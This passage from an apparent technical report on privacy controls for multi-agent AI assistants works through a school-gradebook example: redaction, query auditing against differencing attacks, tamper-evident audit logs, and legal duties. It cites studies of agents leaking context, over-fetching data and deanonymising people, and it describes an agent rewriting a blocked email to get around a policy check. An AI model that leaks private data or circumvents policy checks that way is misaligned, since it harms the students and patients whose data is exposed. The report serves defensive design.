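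These results are far worse than GPT-4o-mini's scores in text-to-SQL, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. In text-to-SQL, the model has to check whether each column is on a list, while in OrgAccess it has to combine conditions about a person's role, location and collaborators. The compliance agent's task lies between the two. Its two rules are short, but it has to apply them to whatever the user types and combine them with a role description in prose.

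Partial access was the hardest answer for the models to get right, with an F1 no higher than 0.165. The rules allow it when an employee meets all the core conditions but only some of those about location or collaboration. A model that can't reliably tell when someone should get part of an answer is unlikely to be good at deciding which part to remove.

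## Redacting results by role

Role-based redaction means removing or masking parts of a result according to the requester's role. Suppose the teacher and S2 both ask for a summary of the exam, and the computation agent writes: "The class average was 74. S1 came first with 91 and S5 came last with 52." The teacher may read all of it, but S2 should get a redacted version, such as "The class average was 74 and the lowest score was 52."

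Refusing the query would also protect S1 and S5, but S2 would not get the average. Anonymising the gradebook would remove the names for every reader, making it useless to the teacher. The system could also avoid fetching S5's score, which is safer than redaction when the query doesn't require the score, but here the system needs it to compute the average.

Redaction is one of the compliance agent's three tasks, but the agent's published instructions don't cover it, so most of the evidence comes from other systems.

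### Masking by the database

Databases can redact without a language model. Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking* describes a SQL Server feature that hides chosen columns in query results from users who lack permission to see them, while the stored data stay the same. An email address might appear as jXXX@XXXX.com. Row-level security, a separate feature, filters out whole rows.

Both features apply fixed rules in code, but neither suits the gradebook well. If the database filters out every row except S2's, it computes all its answers from that one row. It returns S2's own score, 78, as the class average and names S2 as the lowest scorer. Masking the score column keeps all five students in the table, so the database can still find the lowest scorer. It returns "S5", which the mask doesn't hide because it covers only scores, not identifiers.

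MadhumitaTripathyMSFT (2026), in *Dynamic Data Masking*, a post on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog, warns about this kind of inference. Masking changes only what the user sees, and the database still compares the real values when it filters. If S2 asks who failed, an agent might write:

```
SELECT student, score FROM scores WHERE score < 60
```

The result is S5's name next to a masked score. Changing the condition to `score = 52` would confirm the exact number.

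Masking in code can also have bugs. Microsoft had to fix SQL Server 2016 and 2017 because a few types of query returned masked data in full.

The mask depends on who is logged in, so it hides nothing when the computation agent uses its own full permissions.

### Redacting free text with a model

A column mask can't help with a teacher's comment such as "Unlike S5, S2 handed everything in on time." Pattern-matching software can find items with a regular format, such as phone numbers, but this kind of remark has no regular format. A language model can follow a rule written in prose, such as "remove remarks about other students". *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) presents a model that does this and explains its decisions for auditors.

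In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured how well models redact text according to a written policy. They used 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 187 policies, such as one that keeps instructors' names confidential. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts and marked the ones that each policy protects. After a model redacted a text, a second model judged which facts a reader could still infer.

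| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words, range over 11 models | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |

Even the most thorough run left about a fifth of the sensitive facts in place and removed nearly two thirds of the harmless ones. The gradebook should be easier than these emails, because some of the email policies are vague, such as keeping all "strategic" information confidential. The models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

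Rewriting can also introduce errors. About 3% of the facts in GPT-4.1's rewritten texts had no basis in the originals. Some rewrites replaced a name with an invented one, which would be a serious mistake in a school if the new name belonged to another student.

Redaction is harder in a conversation, where a model has to redact each part before the rest arrives. When Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano each text in pieces, it removed 55.2% of the sensitive facts, compared with 64.1% when it had the whole text.

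Karthikeyan and colleagues also found that agents struggled with redaction over several turns. In one scenario, two agents redact documents for a legal team. An agent may remove a project's codename in the first turn but miss it in the third or fourth. Agents handled 58.7% of the 26 scenarios of this type correctly.

They did much worse on context leakage, where an agent reveals private details while doing another task. An agent might ask whether "Project X" is a person or a company and quote the confidential text around the name. Or it might forward a patient's whole medical history when a specialist needs to know about only one symptom. Only 10% of 34 such scenarios were handled correctly. Karthikeyan and colleagues still report that privacy held every time, which they attribute to encryption. None of the scenarios they describe for these two failures includes the compliance agent.

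### What a redactor needs to know

A redactor that receives only the text "S5" can't determine whether to remove it. "S5" answers both "Who has the lowest score?" and "Who joined the class this term?", and S2 already knows the answer to the second question. The name is harmless by itself, but linking it to the first question reveals a sensitive fact.

To make the right decision, the redactor needs the query, the requester's role and the fields that the system used to compute the answer. Each pair of rows below shows why one of these is necessary.

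| Question | Requester | Scores used | Answer | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did anyone fail?" | S2 | All five | Yes | Yes |
| "Did S5 come last?" | S2 | All five | Yes | No |
| "What is S5's score?" | Teacher | S5's | 52 | Yes |
| "What is S5's score?" | S2 | S5's | 52 | No |
| "What is my score?" | S2 | S2's | 78 | Yes |
| "What is my score?" | S2 | S3's | 64 | No |

The first pair differs only in the question, and the second only in the requester. In the third, the computation agent has fetched the wrong row. The redactor can detect this error only if it has a record of where the number came from.

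The compliance agent in *AgentCrypt* already has the query and the role. The computation agent would also have to send the rows and columns it fetched. Ideally, the retrieval tool would report these instead of the agent, since a model that fetched the wrong row might also describe it incorrectly.

Even with all this information, the redactor can do little with a one-word answer. Removing "S5" leaves nothing, which amounts to a refusal. The redactor could tell S2 what the lowest score was instead, but that answers a different question. Redaction is more useful for longer answers, such as the exam summary.

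### Contextual integrity

Many researchers who test language models on privacy use a theory called contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) introduced it as a way to judge whether collecting and sharing information fits the norms of a particular setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information with five parameters. The table applies these parameters to the school's assistant giving S5's exam score to the teacher, and shows how changing any one of them can make the flow inappropriate.

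| Parameter | Appropriate flow | Inappropriate change |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The school's assistant | A friend whom S5 told in confidence |
| Recipient | S5's teacher | S2 |
| Subject | S5 | A student at another school |
| Type of information | Exam score | Notes from a counselling session |
| Transmission principle (the conditions on the flow) | For marking, in confidence | For reading aloud to the class |

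A role describes only the recipient. Permissions add the type of information, and a view such as own_score adds the subject. But a role doesn't normally express the transmission principle, so a system that checks only roles would treat a teacher who is marking the same as one who wants to read the scores aloud. A role can also fit a person only some of the time. A teacher who is S1's parent may be logged in as a teacher but asking as a parent how S1's rivals did.

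Nissenbaum accepts that a system for a closed setting can leave out some parameters. A hospital's access control, for example, need only cover a limited range of people and records. The designer must then make sure the assumptions about the setting stay true.

The theory also has to deal with facts that people infer from other facts. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest reveals that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Later, at a party, a man says that he was the first person to confess to this priest. Another guest can work out from the two remarks together that the man is a murderer. A redactor that checked each remark separately would probably pass both. It would probably also pass "The lowest score is 52" and "S5 came last," which together reveal that S5 scored 52.

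People often disagree about what the context requires them to redact. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. They removed 89.4% of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in any setting, but only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depends on the setting. Some people removed nearly all of these context-dependent items, while others removed hardly any. A school therefore can't leave such cases to common sense, whether a person or a model does the redacting.

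The researchers also tested 35 models on 200 documents. The largest models averaged 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the 48 documents that people had also redacted, these models averaged 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for the participants' combined choices. The scores provide little evidence of whether models understand context, because the scoring generally accepts either redacting or keeping an item that depends on context, as long as any redaction covers the whole item. The benchmark also leaves out the user's query, which the gradebook example depends on.

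### Limiting what each agent sees

A system can avoid some redaction by giving the model that writes the answer only the permitted information. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this with meeting summaries in *1-2-3 Check*, a paper for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. In each meeting, the participants discuss public information and a secret about someone who joins later. The summary should include the public information but keep the secret from the latecomer.

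An extractor agent lists what happened in the meeting, a checker agent labels each item as private or public, and an executor agent writes the summary. In two-agent setups, the extractor also labels the items. The researchers varied whether the executor received all the labelled items or only the public ones, and whether it could also read the original transcript. The table shows selected results as percentages of summaries.

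| Model and setup | Leaks secret | Omits public information | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, one agent | 29.5 | 23.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama, one agent with step-by-step reasoning | 3.0 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Llama, two agents, public items only, no transcript | 0.5 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama, three agents, public items only, with transcript | 3.0 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o, one agent | 23.0 | 12.0 | 26.3 |
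| GPT-4o, one agent with step-by-step reasoning | 2.0 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o, three agents, public items only, no transcript | 15.0 | 8.5 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o, three agents, labelled items, no transcript | 8.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 |

For both models, a three-agent setup made the fewest errors overall, but the best arrangement differed between them and the margins of error are wide. A single agent that reasoned first leaked very little, so the extra agents helped mainly by keeping more of the public information in the summaries.

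The secrets behind GPT-4o's 15% leak rate must have come from items that the checker wrongly passed as public, because the executor in that setup had neither the transcript nor the items labelled private. Restricting the last agent's access doesn't prevent leaks caused by labelling mistakes.

In a gradebook, ordinary code can do much of the checker's work because the data are already in rows and columns. The code could pass only 78, 74 and 52 to the model that writes S2's answer. That model would then have no other scores to redact.

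### Fetching less in the first place

Most tests of privacy look at what an agent says or sends. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also checked what agents fetched. It gave ten agents 1,182 ordinary tasks with no attacker involved. Each task could be completed without fetching unnecessary private data. In one, an agent needed two laboratory results from a patient's record. It could request just those two fields, or request every field and also receive the patient's national ID number and home address.

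Every agent fetched private data it didn't need. The rate ranged from 6.8% of tasks for Llama 3.2 3B to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the Llama model completed only 54% of its tasks, and agents that completed more generally fetched more, so an agent's rate can be low because it completed fewer tasks.

After each task, the researchers turned off the agent's tools and asked about a private detail from the case. Between 17% and 58% of the replies disclosed it. An agent whose first answer reveals nothing private can therefore still disclose private details later, though the test doesn't measure how often users would ask such questions. For example, an agent that has read the whole gradebook to find S2's score may reveal S5's score when S2 asks something else.

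Zhang and colleagues added a privacy instruction to the system prompt of five agents. Unnecessary fetching fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it stayed above half its original rate for all five agents. Five of the ten agents disclosed more in cases where the data contained warnings such as "CONFIDENTIAL" than in cases where it didn't. The warnings may have backfired, but these were different sets of cases, so something else might explain the difference.

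Limits in the retrieval tool's code would be more dependable than instructions or warnings, because the model can't receive more than the tool returns.

### Recognising people after redaction

Removing a name doesn't necessarily hide who a text is about. If the assistant tells S2 that "a student who joined this term scored 52", S2 knows that the student is S5.

Language models make this kind of identification easier for strangers too. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), organisations that release large collections of text usually use automatic tools to remove names and other explicit identifiers. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a few prompts and widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists, published by Anthropic, to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee.

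*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. With the sparsest data, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. The agents also identified people from redacted conversations with AI systems. In another test, agents sometimes linked records to people without being asked.

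S2 needs no such tools, because classmates already know who joined late, who was ill and who sat an extra exam. A redactor that removes only names and ID numbers is therefore weakest against classmates, the people most likely to be curious.

### Over-redaction and visible gaps

Redacting more soon makes the answers useless. On a second benchmark, Li, Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model kept private information private in more than 92% of cases in a three-agent system, but its helpfulness score was below 1.6 out of 3, the lowest of the six models. In a school with over-redaction, the teacher might receive only "The class average was 74. [Removed.]"

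The redactor's choice of which words to remove also matters. Hiding the numbers in the exam summary gives "S1 came first with [score] and S5 came last with [score]", which still reveals the ranking. Hiding the names gives "[student] came first with 91", which still reveals the highest score, and S2 isn't entitled to that either.

Labels such as "[student]" keep a text readable but reveal what kind of information is missing. *Redakto* (2026), a tool that removes personal information before a user sends text to a chatbot, includes both labelled and random masks. Leaving out the label may not hide the type of information. Jeon and colleagues cite RedactBuster, a 2024 system that works out the type of item removed from a document. A mask of the same length as the original can reveal even more. Two asterisks in place of a score rule out 100, and in a small class the length of a hidden name may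 identify the student.

A redaction can itself reveal sensitive information. If S2 receives a class list with "[note removed]" next to S5 and nothing next to anyone else, S2 learns that S5 has a note on file. The system should either omit the notes column or show the same marker for every student.

As with refusals, a gap can leak a value if the decision to hide it depends on that value. If a model hid only failing scores, every gap would reveal a fail. Deciding from the query, the role and the fields used is safer, because these usually don't depend on anyone's score. Conditional queries are an exception, because the result of the condition can determine which fields the system reads next. When S2 asks for one number if S5 passed and another if not, the system reads S5's score either way, so a redactor that checks the fields would withhold the number in both cases.

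The explanation for a refusal can leak information too. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe an assistant that turns down a meeting by saying that its principal is seeing Dr. Smith at that time. A school's assistant might similarly tell S2 that it can't discuss S5's score because S5 is upset about failing. A fixed message avoids this. In another test, Karthikeyan and colleagues deleted the access policies for some of the data and sent 120 queries for it. Every time, the system stopped before returning any data and gave an error message that doesn't depend on the data. If a gradebook policy were missing, the message would be the same whether the score was 52 or 91.

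## Logging: what a record of requests can show and prevent

Filters and redactors make mistakes, and a school can find those mistakes only if it keeps an audit log, a record of each request and what the system did with it. Karthikeyan and colleagues assign logging to the compliance agent but don't describe the log or its use. The school could read the log afterwards to reconstruct what happened. The system could also check the log before answering the next request. This is called query auditing, and it is the only one of the two uses that can prevent a leak.

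### What an entry should contain

Suppose S2 asks who has the lowest score, the compliance agent forwards the question, and S2 learns that it was S5. A full entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated requester | S2, from the school login | Who learned the answer |
| Delegates | Output, compliance and computation agents | Which agents handled the request |
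| Role | Student | Which rules applied at the time |
| Original wording | "Who has the lowest score?" | Whether an agent changed the question |
| Query run | Sort students by score, return the first | Whether the system answered the question S2 asked |
| Fields read | All five names and scores | Whose data entered an agent's context |
| Decision | Forward | Whether the filter approved the request or never saw it |
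| Rule applied | None | Whether the filter misread a rule or overlooked it |
| Answer released | "S5" | Whether S2 received a name or a number |

The entry also needs a time and a query number. If a model fills in the "rule applied" field, it records only the model's explanation of its decision, which may not be the real reason.

Leaving the answer out of the log would do the most to hide this leak. The question alone doesn't show what S2 learned, because the computation agent might have replied with 52, which S2 is allowed to know. The fields read don't show it either, since the class average uses the same column. An investigator could rerun the logged query, but the result might differ if a teacher had since corrected a score. The output agent might also have added something to the result when it wrote its reply, so the log should contain the text that S2 saw.

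Logging more entries can't make up for a field the log doesn't record. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, treat a rule as having three possible verdicts: complied, violated, or undecidable from the record. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the verdict is always undecidable. A school that logs every request but never logs answers can't check whether its rule against revealing rankings was followed.

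Some published formats have this gap. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the calling agent, the agent called, the permissions used and the outcome, but has no field for the question or the answer. S2's request would appear as "completed". According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit record for its AI assistant, Copilot, lists the files Copilot read and any policy that blocked access. It identifies the prompt and response by number but doesn't include their text. For S2's question, the record would list the gradebook file, as it would for a question about S2's own score.

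Refused requests belong in the log too. If S2 asks for S5's score, is refused, and then asks who came last, the second question looks more suspicious. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, and a person then approves the new version. A log containing only the final email can't show whether the agent was correcting a mistake or getting around the rule.

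With three agents, the school also has to connect three sets of log entries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a common record format for every transfer. When one agent delegates to another, the record would include the task, the permissions passed on and the result returned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping such records coherent across agents and organisations. In *AgentCrypt*, each request already includes its query number, which could link the entries.

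### Combining harmless answers

Suppose the school allows students to ask for the average of any group of four or more. S2 asks for the average of all five students and gets 74. S2 then asks for the average without S5 and gets 79.5. Both groups are large enough, but

5 × 74 − 4 × 79.5 = 370 − 318 = 52,

which is S5's score. This is called a differencing attack. A filter that judges each question by itself would allow both.

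To catch it, an auditor needs the earlier answers. After S2 has asked queries q₁, …, qₜ and received answers a₁, …, aₜ, the gradebooks that are still possible from S2's point of view are

Cₜ = {D′ : q₁(D′) = a₁, …, qₜ(D′) = aₜ}.

A student's score is exposed if it is the same in every gradebook in Cₜ. After the first answer, S5 could still have many different scores, because the other four could make up the difference. After the second, S5 has 52 in every remaining gradebook. This standard is looser than the earlier test for a single query, which forbids any new information beyond what the policy permits.

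*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, distinguishes offline from online auditing. An offline auditor checks a finished list of queries and answers for anything forbidden. If it ran at the end of the month, for example, it would discover then that S2 had learned S5's score. An online auditor runs the same check before each answer, so it would refuse the second average.

S2 may be able to learn S5's score by asking the same question twice. If the teacher enters S5's score last, S2 can ask for the class average the day before and the day after. The answers are 79.5 and 74, and anyone who knows that S5's score was the only change can work out that it was 52. The auditor therefore has to know which version of the gradebook each answer came from.

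Students can also share their answers. S2 could ask for one average and S3 for the other, and an auditor that kept a separate history for each student would miss the connection. An auditor that kept a shared history would catch it, but then S2's questions would limit what everyone else could ask. S3 would also learn from the refusal that somebody had already asked a related question.

### How a refusal can reveal a score

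Suppose instead that S2 may ask for the highest score in any group, as long as nobody's exact score is exposed. Assume that S2 knows nothing else about the scores and that scores have no upper or lower limit. S2 asks for the highest score among S1, S3 and S4 and gets 91, which any of the three might have scored. S2 then asks for the highest score among S3 and S4. The true answer is 85.

Shmatikov's slides include a theorem for checking such cases. For each student i, let mᵢ be the lowest answer to any query whose group includes i, which is the highest score that student could have. If only one student in a group could have scored the answer for that group, the answers expose that student's score. With both answers, m₁ = 91 and m₃ = m₄ = 85, so only S1 could have scored the 91.

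An auditor that looked at the 85 would therefore refuse to release it. But if S3 or S4 had scored 91, the second answer would have been 91 and the auditor would have allowed it. S2 can conclude from the refusal that neither of them scored 91 and that S1 did, which is what the answer would have revealed.

In another example in the slides, from Kobbi Nissim, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The auditor refuses. The user can then infer that all three numbers are 5, because any larger maximum would leave the individual values uncertain.

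In *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a way to keep an auditor's refusals from revealing data. An auditor is simulatable if someone who knows only the queries and the earlier answers could reproduce its decisions. The requester already knows both, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. The auditor must therefore decide without looking at the true answer to the new query or any other data the requester hasn't received.

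In the example, the auditor would check every answer that is still possible. An answer of 91 would be harmless, but any lower answer would expose S1. The auditor would therefore refuse the query regardless of what S3 and S4 had scored, so S2 would learn nothing from the refusal.

The drawback is that the auditor refuses some harmless queries. If S4 had scored 91, S2 could safely have received the answer. The auditor would also have to refuse "What is the highest score among S1 and S5?", because an answer above 91 could only be S5's score.

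Real scores make the problem worse because they have limits. If the lowest possible score is 0, a highest score of 0 reveals that everyone in the group scored 0. An auditor that refused whenever some possible answer exposed a score would therefore refuse every question about a highest score. Shmatikov describes the same difficulty for yes-or-no data. If S2 asks how many of S3 and S4 passed, an answer of 2 reveals both results. An auditor that looked at the real data could answer more questions, but its refusals could then leak information.

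Kenthapadi and colleagues also proposed a less absolute standard, under which a breach occurs when the answers cause too large a change in the probability that a value lies in some small interval. This standard permits more answers, but the school has to decide how large a change is too large and make assumptions about how scores are distributed. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* presents a later method for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

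Averages are easier to audit if the auditor ignores the limits on scores. Once S2 has the class average, the average for everyone except S5 reveals S5's score, whatever the numbers are. The auditor can therefore decide to refuse the second query by looking only at which students are in each group.

*AgentCrypt*'s compliance agent decides whether to forward a query before the computation agent reads the data, so a refusal can't depend on the answer. This holds only if the compliance agent's context contains no other private data. The compliance agent also decrypts results, and if its context still held S4's earlier results when it judged S2's request, its refusals could leak them.

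Query auditing suits a fixed table better than an assistant with many sources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, argues that query-auditing methods don't transfer directly to an agent that combines emails, calendars and documents in ordinary language. The literature it covers contains no mechanism that limits the information an agent accumulates to what its original task requires. Checks on individual calls don't detect when an agent has collected more than that, so only a later audit can find it. In the gradebook, an auditor could track averages exactly but would struggle with a teacher's comment that S5 "did worse than everyone else".

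### Who writes the log

If the compliance agent wrote the log, it might skip an entry by chance, leave an important detail out of a summary, or follow a user's request not to keep a record. The code that passes messages between the agents can write the log without these problems, as long as what it records doesn't depend on the model's output.

Audit logs can be incomplete even in widely used products. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a company's files, and its audit log is supposed to record the files it uses. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that some were missing. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, when a user asked for a summary of a file without a link to it, Copilot gave the summary but the log did not record the file. Korman had been testing a product that relied on the log,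 and found that it could omit files by accident, even when no one was trying to hide them.

Microsoft changed the behaviour within days of Korman's report and told Korman that the full fix would arrive on August 17. It classified the problem as "important" but said it had no plans to notify customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test after the fix, in which the tester asked for a summary with no link or reference. This time the log listed the files.

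Copilot could open only files the user was already allowed to read, so the gap didn't give anyone new permissions. But an employee could have gone through confidential files before leaving for a competitor, and the log wouldn't have named the files. Neither account explains the cause. Since leaving out the link also removed the file from the log, the logging code may have relied on the references in Copilot's answer rather than on which files it opened. If so, the log depended on the model's output even though code wrote it. This is another reason for the gradebook's retrieval tool to report the rows it reads.

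Logs of administrators' actions can have gaps as well. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents didn't consistently log changes such as removing an agent's login requirement.

### Detecting changes to the log

Even a complete log is of little use if someone can quietly edit it. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and records each decision in a log that makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that is practically impossible to reproduce from different data. Each entry's hash covers its own data and the hash of the entry before it:

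hₙ = SHA-256(dataₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces. Changing "S5" to "52" in an old entry would change its hash, which would no longer match the one used in the next entry. Aegis also signs each entry with a secret key, so an outsider can't recalculate the later hashes and pass off the result as genuine.

The checks and logging added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, which is negligible next to a model's response time. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set built by Yuan and colleagues, but it also blocked six of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing an ordinary "or" condition that resembled an attack.

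Aegis would probably allow S2's ranking query and log it, unless the school added a policy against it. Its patterns match things like malicious commands and leaked card numbers, and a query that sorts students by score contains nothing of that kind. Nian and colleagues, who include two of Aegis's developers, note that it records the agent that made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so the log might name the computation agent but not S2.

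A hash chain can't show that the system failed to write an entry. Aegis misses any call that bypasses its code in the agent's software, and the chain would still look intact. Unless the school had stored the latest hash elsewhere, someone could also delete the most recent entries undetected, because the shorter chain would still be valid. Whoever controls the signing key can rewrite the whole log. The key and a copy of the latest hash should therefore be out of reach of the agents and, ideally, of the people whose actions the log records.

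If a log is missing, investigators can recover some information from the text the agents produced. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. The method identified which agent wrote a piece of text with about 82–87% accuracy. It can't check whether the text broke a policy, and a reply like "S5" would be too short to carry a reliable signal.

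### The log is also private data

A log that includes every answer contains S5's score, S5's last-place rank and the name of everyone who asked about them. It may also contain information that isn't in the gradebook. A parent might write, "S5 has been in hospital. Can you tell me which exams S5 missed?" The system could refuse the request and still log the information about S5's health.

The school therefore needs rules for who can read the log, and should record access to it. The answer field is the most useful for finding leaks and often the most sensitive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long an organisation keeps the records. The school could encrypt answers so that only an investigator can read them, while technicians could still see that a request had failed.

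Storing a plain hash of the answer wouldn't protect it. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are only 101 possibilities, so anyone could hash each one and look for a match.

Deleting old entries reduces what a thief could steal, but it can weaken query auditing. If the entry showing that S2 received the class average is deleted after six months, S2 can then ask for the average without S5 and work out S5's figure from the two. The auditor could keep only the queries and answers it needs for its calculations, but even this reduced history would be sensitive.

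Detailed logs can have legal consequences too. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that if a log shows Copilot opened certain files, an opponent in a lawsuit might demand those files as potentially relevant.

### What the law requires

FERPA's record-keeping rule fits the gradebook problem unusually well. Schools must record each request for access to a student's identifiable information and each disclosure of it. The record must include who asked for or received the information and their legitimate interest in it, and the school must keep the record as long as it keeps the student's education records. Exceptions include requests by the student or the student's parents, by school officials with a legitimate educational interest, and by people who have written consent. The teacher's ordinary questions therefore don't need an entry, but S2's request for S5's score appears to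 need one, even if the system refuses it.

The record of a request belongs with the file of the student whose data was requested. If S2 asks "Who has the lowest score?" and the answer is S5, a log sorted by requester would put the request under S2. The school can file the disclosure under S5 only if it knows the answer, which is another reason to log the answer.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires health-care organisations to record activity in systems that contain electronic health information and to review those records regularly, but it doesn't specify which fields the records must contain. Under the Privacy Rule, patients can ask for an account of certain disclosures from the previous six years, excluding those for treatment, payment and routine operations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that HIPAA's audit requirements assume a single application, whereas a chain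 of agents may spread the evidence across several.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically over their lifetime (Article 12). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19). An assistant that only looks up scores may not count as high-risk, because the Act's education category covers uses such as deciding admissions, grading students and monitoring exams, and some narrow procedural tasks are exempt. The Act leaves the design of the log to the provider, so it doesn't require a compliance agent or a hash chain.

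The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for categories such as education. An organisation should check the current timetable.

### How many organisations can audit their agents

In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. The second ability is closer to what an investigator needs, because a school might know that its assistant reads the gradebook but be unable to find out what the assistant told S2.

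Tracing an action to a person seems harder still. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) reports that only 28% of organisations surveyed could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, reported in February that 84% of organisations in the same survey doubted they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls. In a separate survey, described in the Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

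Companies that sell identity and access products commissioned both of the Alliance's surveys, and they benefit if customers worry about these gaps. The answers are also self-reported, and the Copilot case suggests some organisations may be too confident. Until August 2025, a company with auditing switched on could have wrongly believed it had a record of every file Copilot used.

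## Enforcement outside the model

A log can show the school that S2 learned who came last, but only afterwards. To prevent the leak, something has to decide whether S2 may read the answer before S2 gets it. The case for leaving that decision to program code instead of a language model rests on three premises:

1. A model's output is probabilistic, so nobody can guarantee what it will do with a given request.
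2. In a regulated setting, a single leak is a breach.
3. Program code can express the access policy and will apply it the same way every time.

Karthikeyan and colleagues make a similar argument and want private data to stay private even if every agent in the system misbehaves. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, compare an agent to a "talented, corruptible employee" whose proposals always need checking. None of the three premises is quite right as stated, but a weaker version of the conclusion holds.

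### Is randomness the problem?

An operator can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next word. The compliance agent would then treat "Who has the lowest score?" almost identically each time, but it might forward the question every time. Encryption also uses random numbers and has a tiny chance of failing, but cryptographers can prove a limit on that chance by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. For a language model, operators can only measure error rates on the requests that somebody thought to test.

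These rates can be high. Karthikeyan and colleagues cite PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark in which agents with privacy instructions in their prompts still leaked private information in about 26% of simulated scenarios when running on GPT-4 and about 39% when running on Llama 3 70B. Newer models may do better, but a lower rate on known questions is weak evidence of how a model will handle a student's new wording. A second model acting as a guard has the same weakness, and Ji and colleagues point to attacks that compromise the guarding model too.

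### Is one leak a breach?

A single disclosure can count as a breach. Under HIPAA's rules, an improper disclosure of health information is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The duty to take precautions is separate and less absolute. HIPAA's Security Rule requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards, and European data protection law requires security appropriate to the risk. FERPA requires schools to use "reasonable methods" to limit staff to the records they need. Its main sanction, the loss of federal money, applies to schools with a "policy or practice" of improper release, not to those that make an isolated mistake.

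Schools have never had a leak rate of zero. Clerks sometimes hand over the wrong transcript or say too much on the phone. In the redaction test described earlier, the largest models did slightly better than people. Requiring a leak rate of zero would therefore rule out clerks as well as models.

This weakens the second premise but does little to justify the compliance agent. A clerk's mistakes are scattered, and a clerk may become suspicious when the same student keeps asking odd questions. The compliance agent let through a whole category of forbidden questions, which any student could repeat and pass on to friends, so its failure is closer to a practice than to an accident. A school that knew about the gap would also find it hard to call the filter reasonable if a simple check in code would close it.

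### Can code express the policy?

It is easy to write code that lets S2 read only S2's row, but hard to write code that applies "legitimate educational interest" or follows a head teacher's email asking staff to be discreet about a bereaved student.

Even a precise rule can lose its meaning when it is translated into code. Wei and Xiong give the example of permission to send a particular summary to Alice. The permission becomes a credential for sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid, which passes without restricting the recipient to Alice. A school's ban on revealing rankings could similarly become a ban on reading the "rank" column, although the gradebook has no such column.

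The school can still use a model or a person to interpret such rules, as long as their decisions can only narrow what the code allows. If either makes a mistake, S2 then gets at most what the code permits. Code should therefore enforce whatever part of the policy it can express. How much this helps depends on how large that part is, and in particular on whether it covers ranking queries.

### Policy tags and encrypted results

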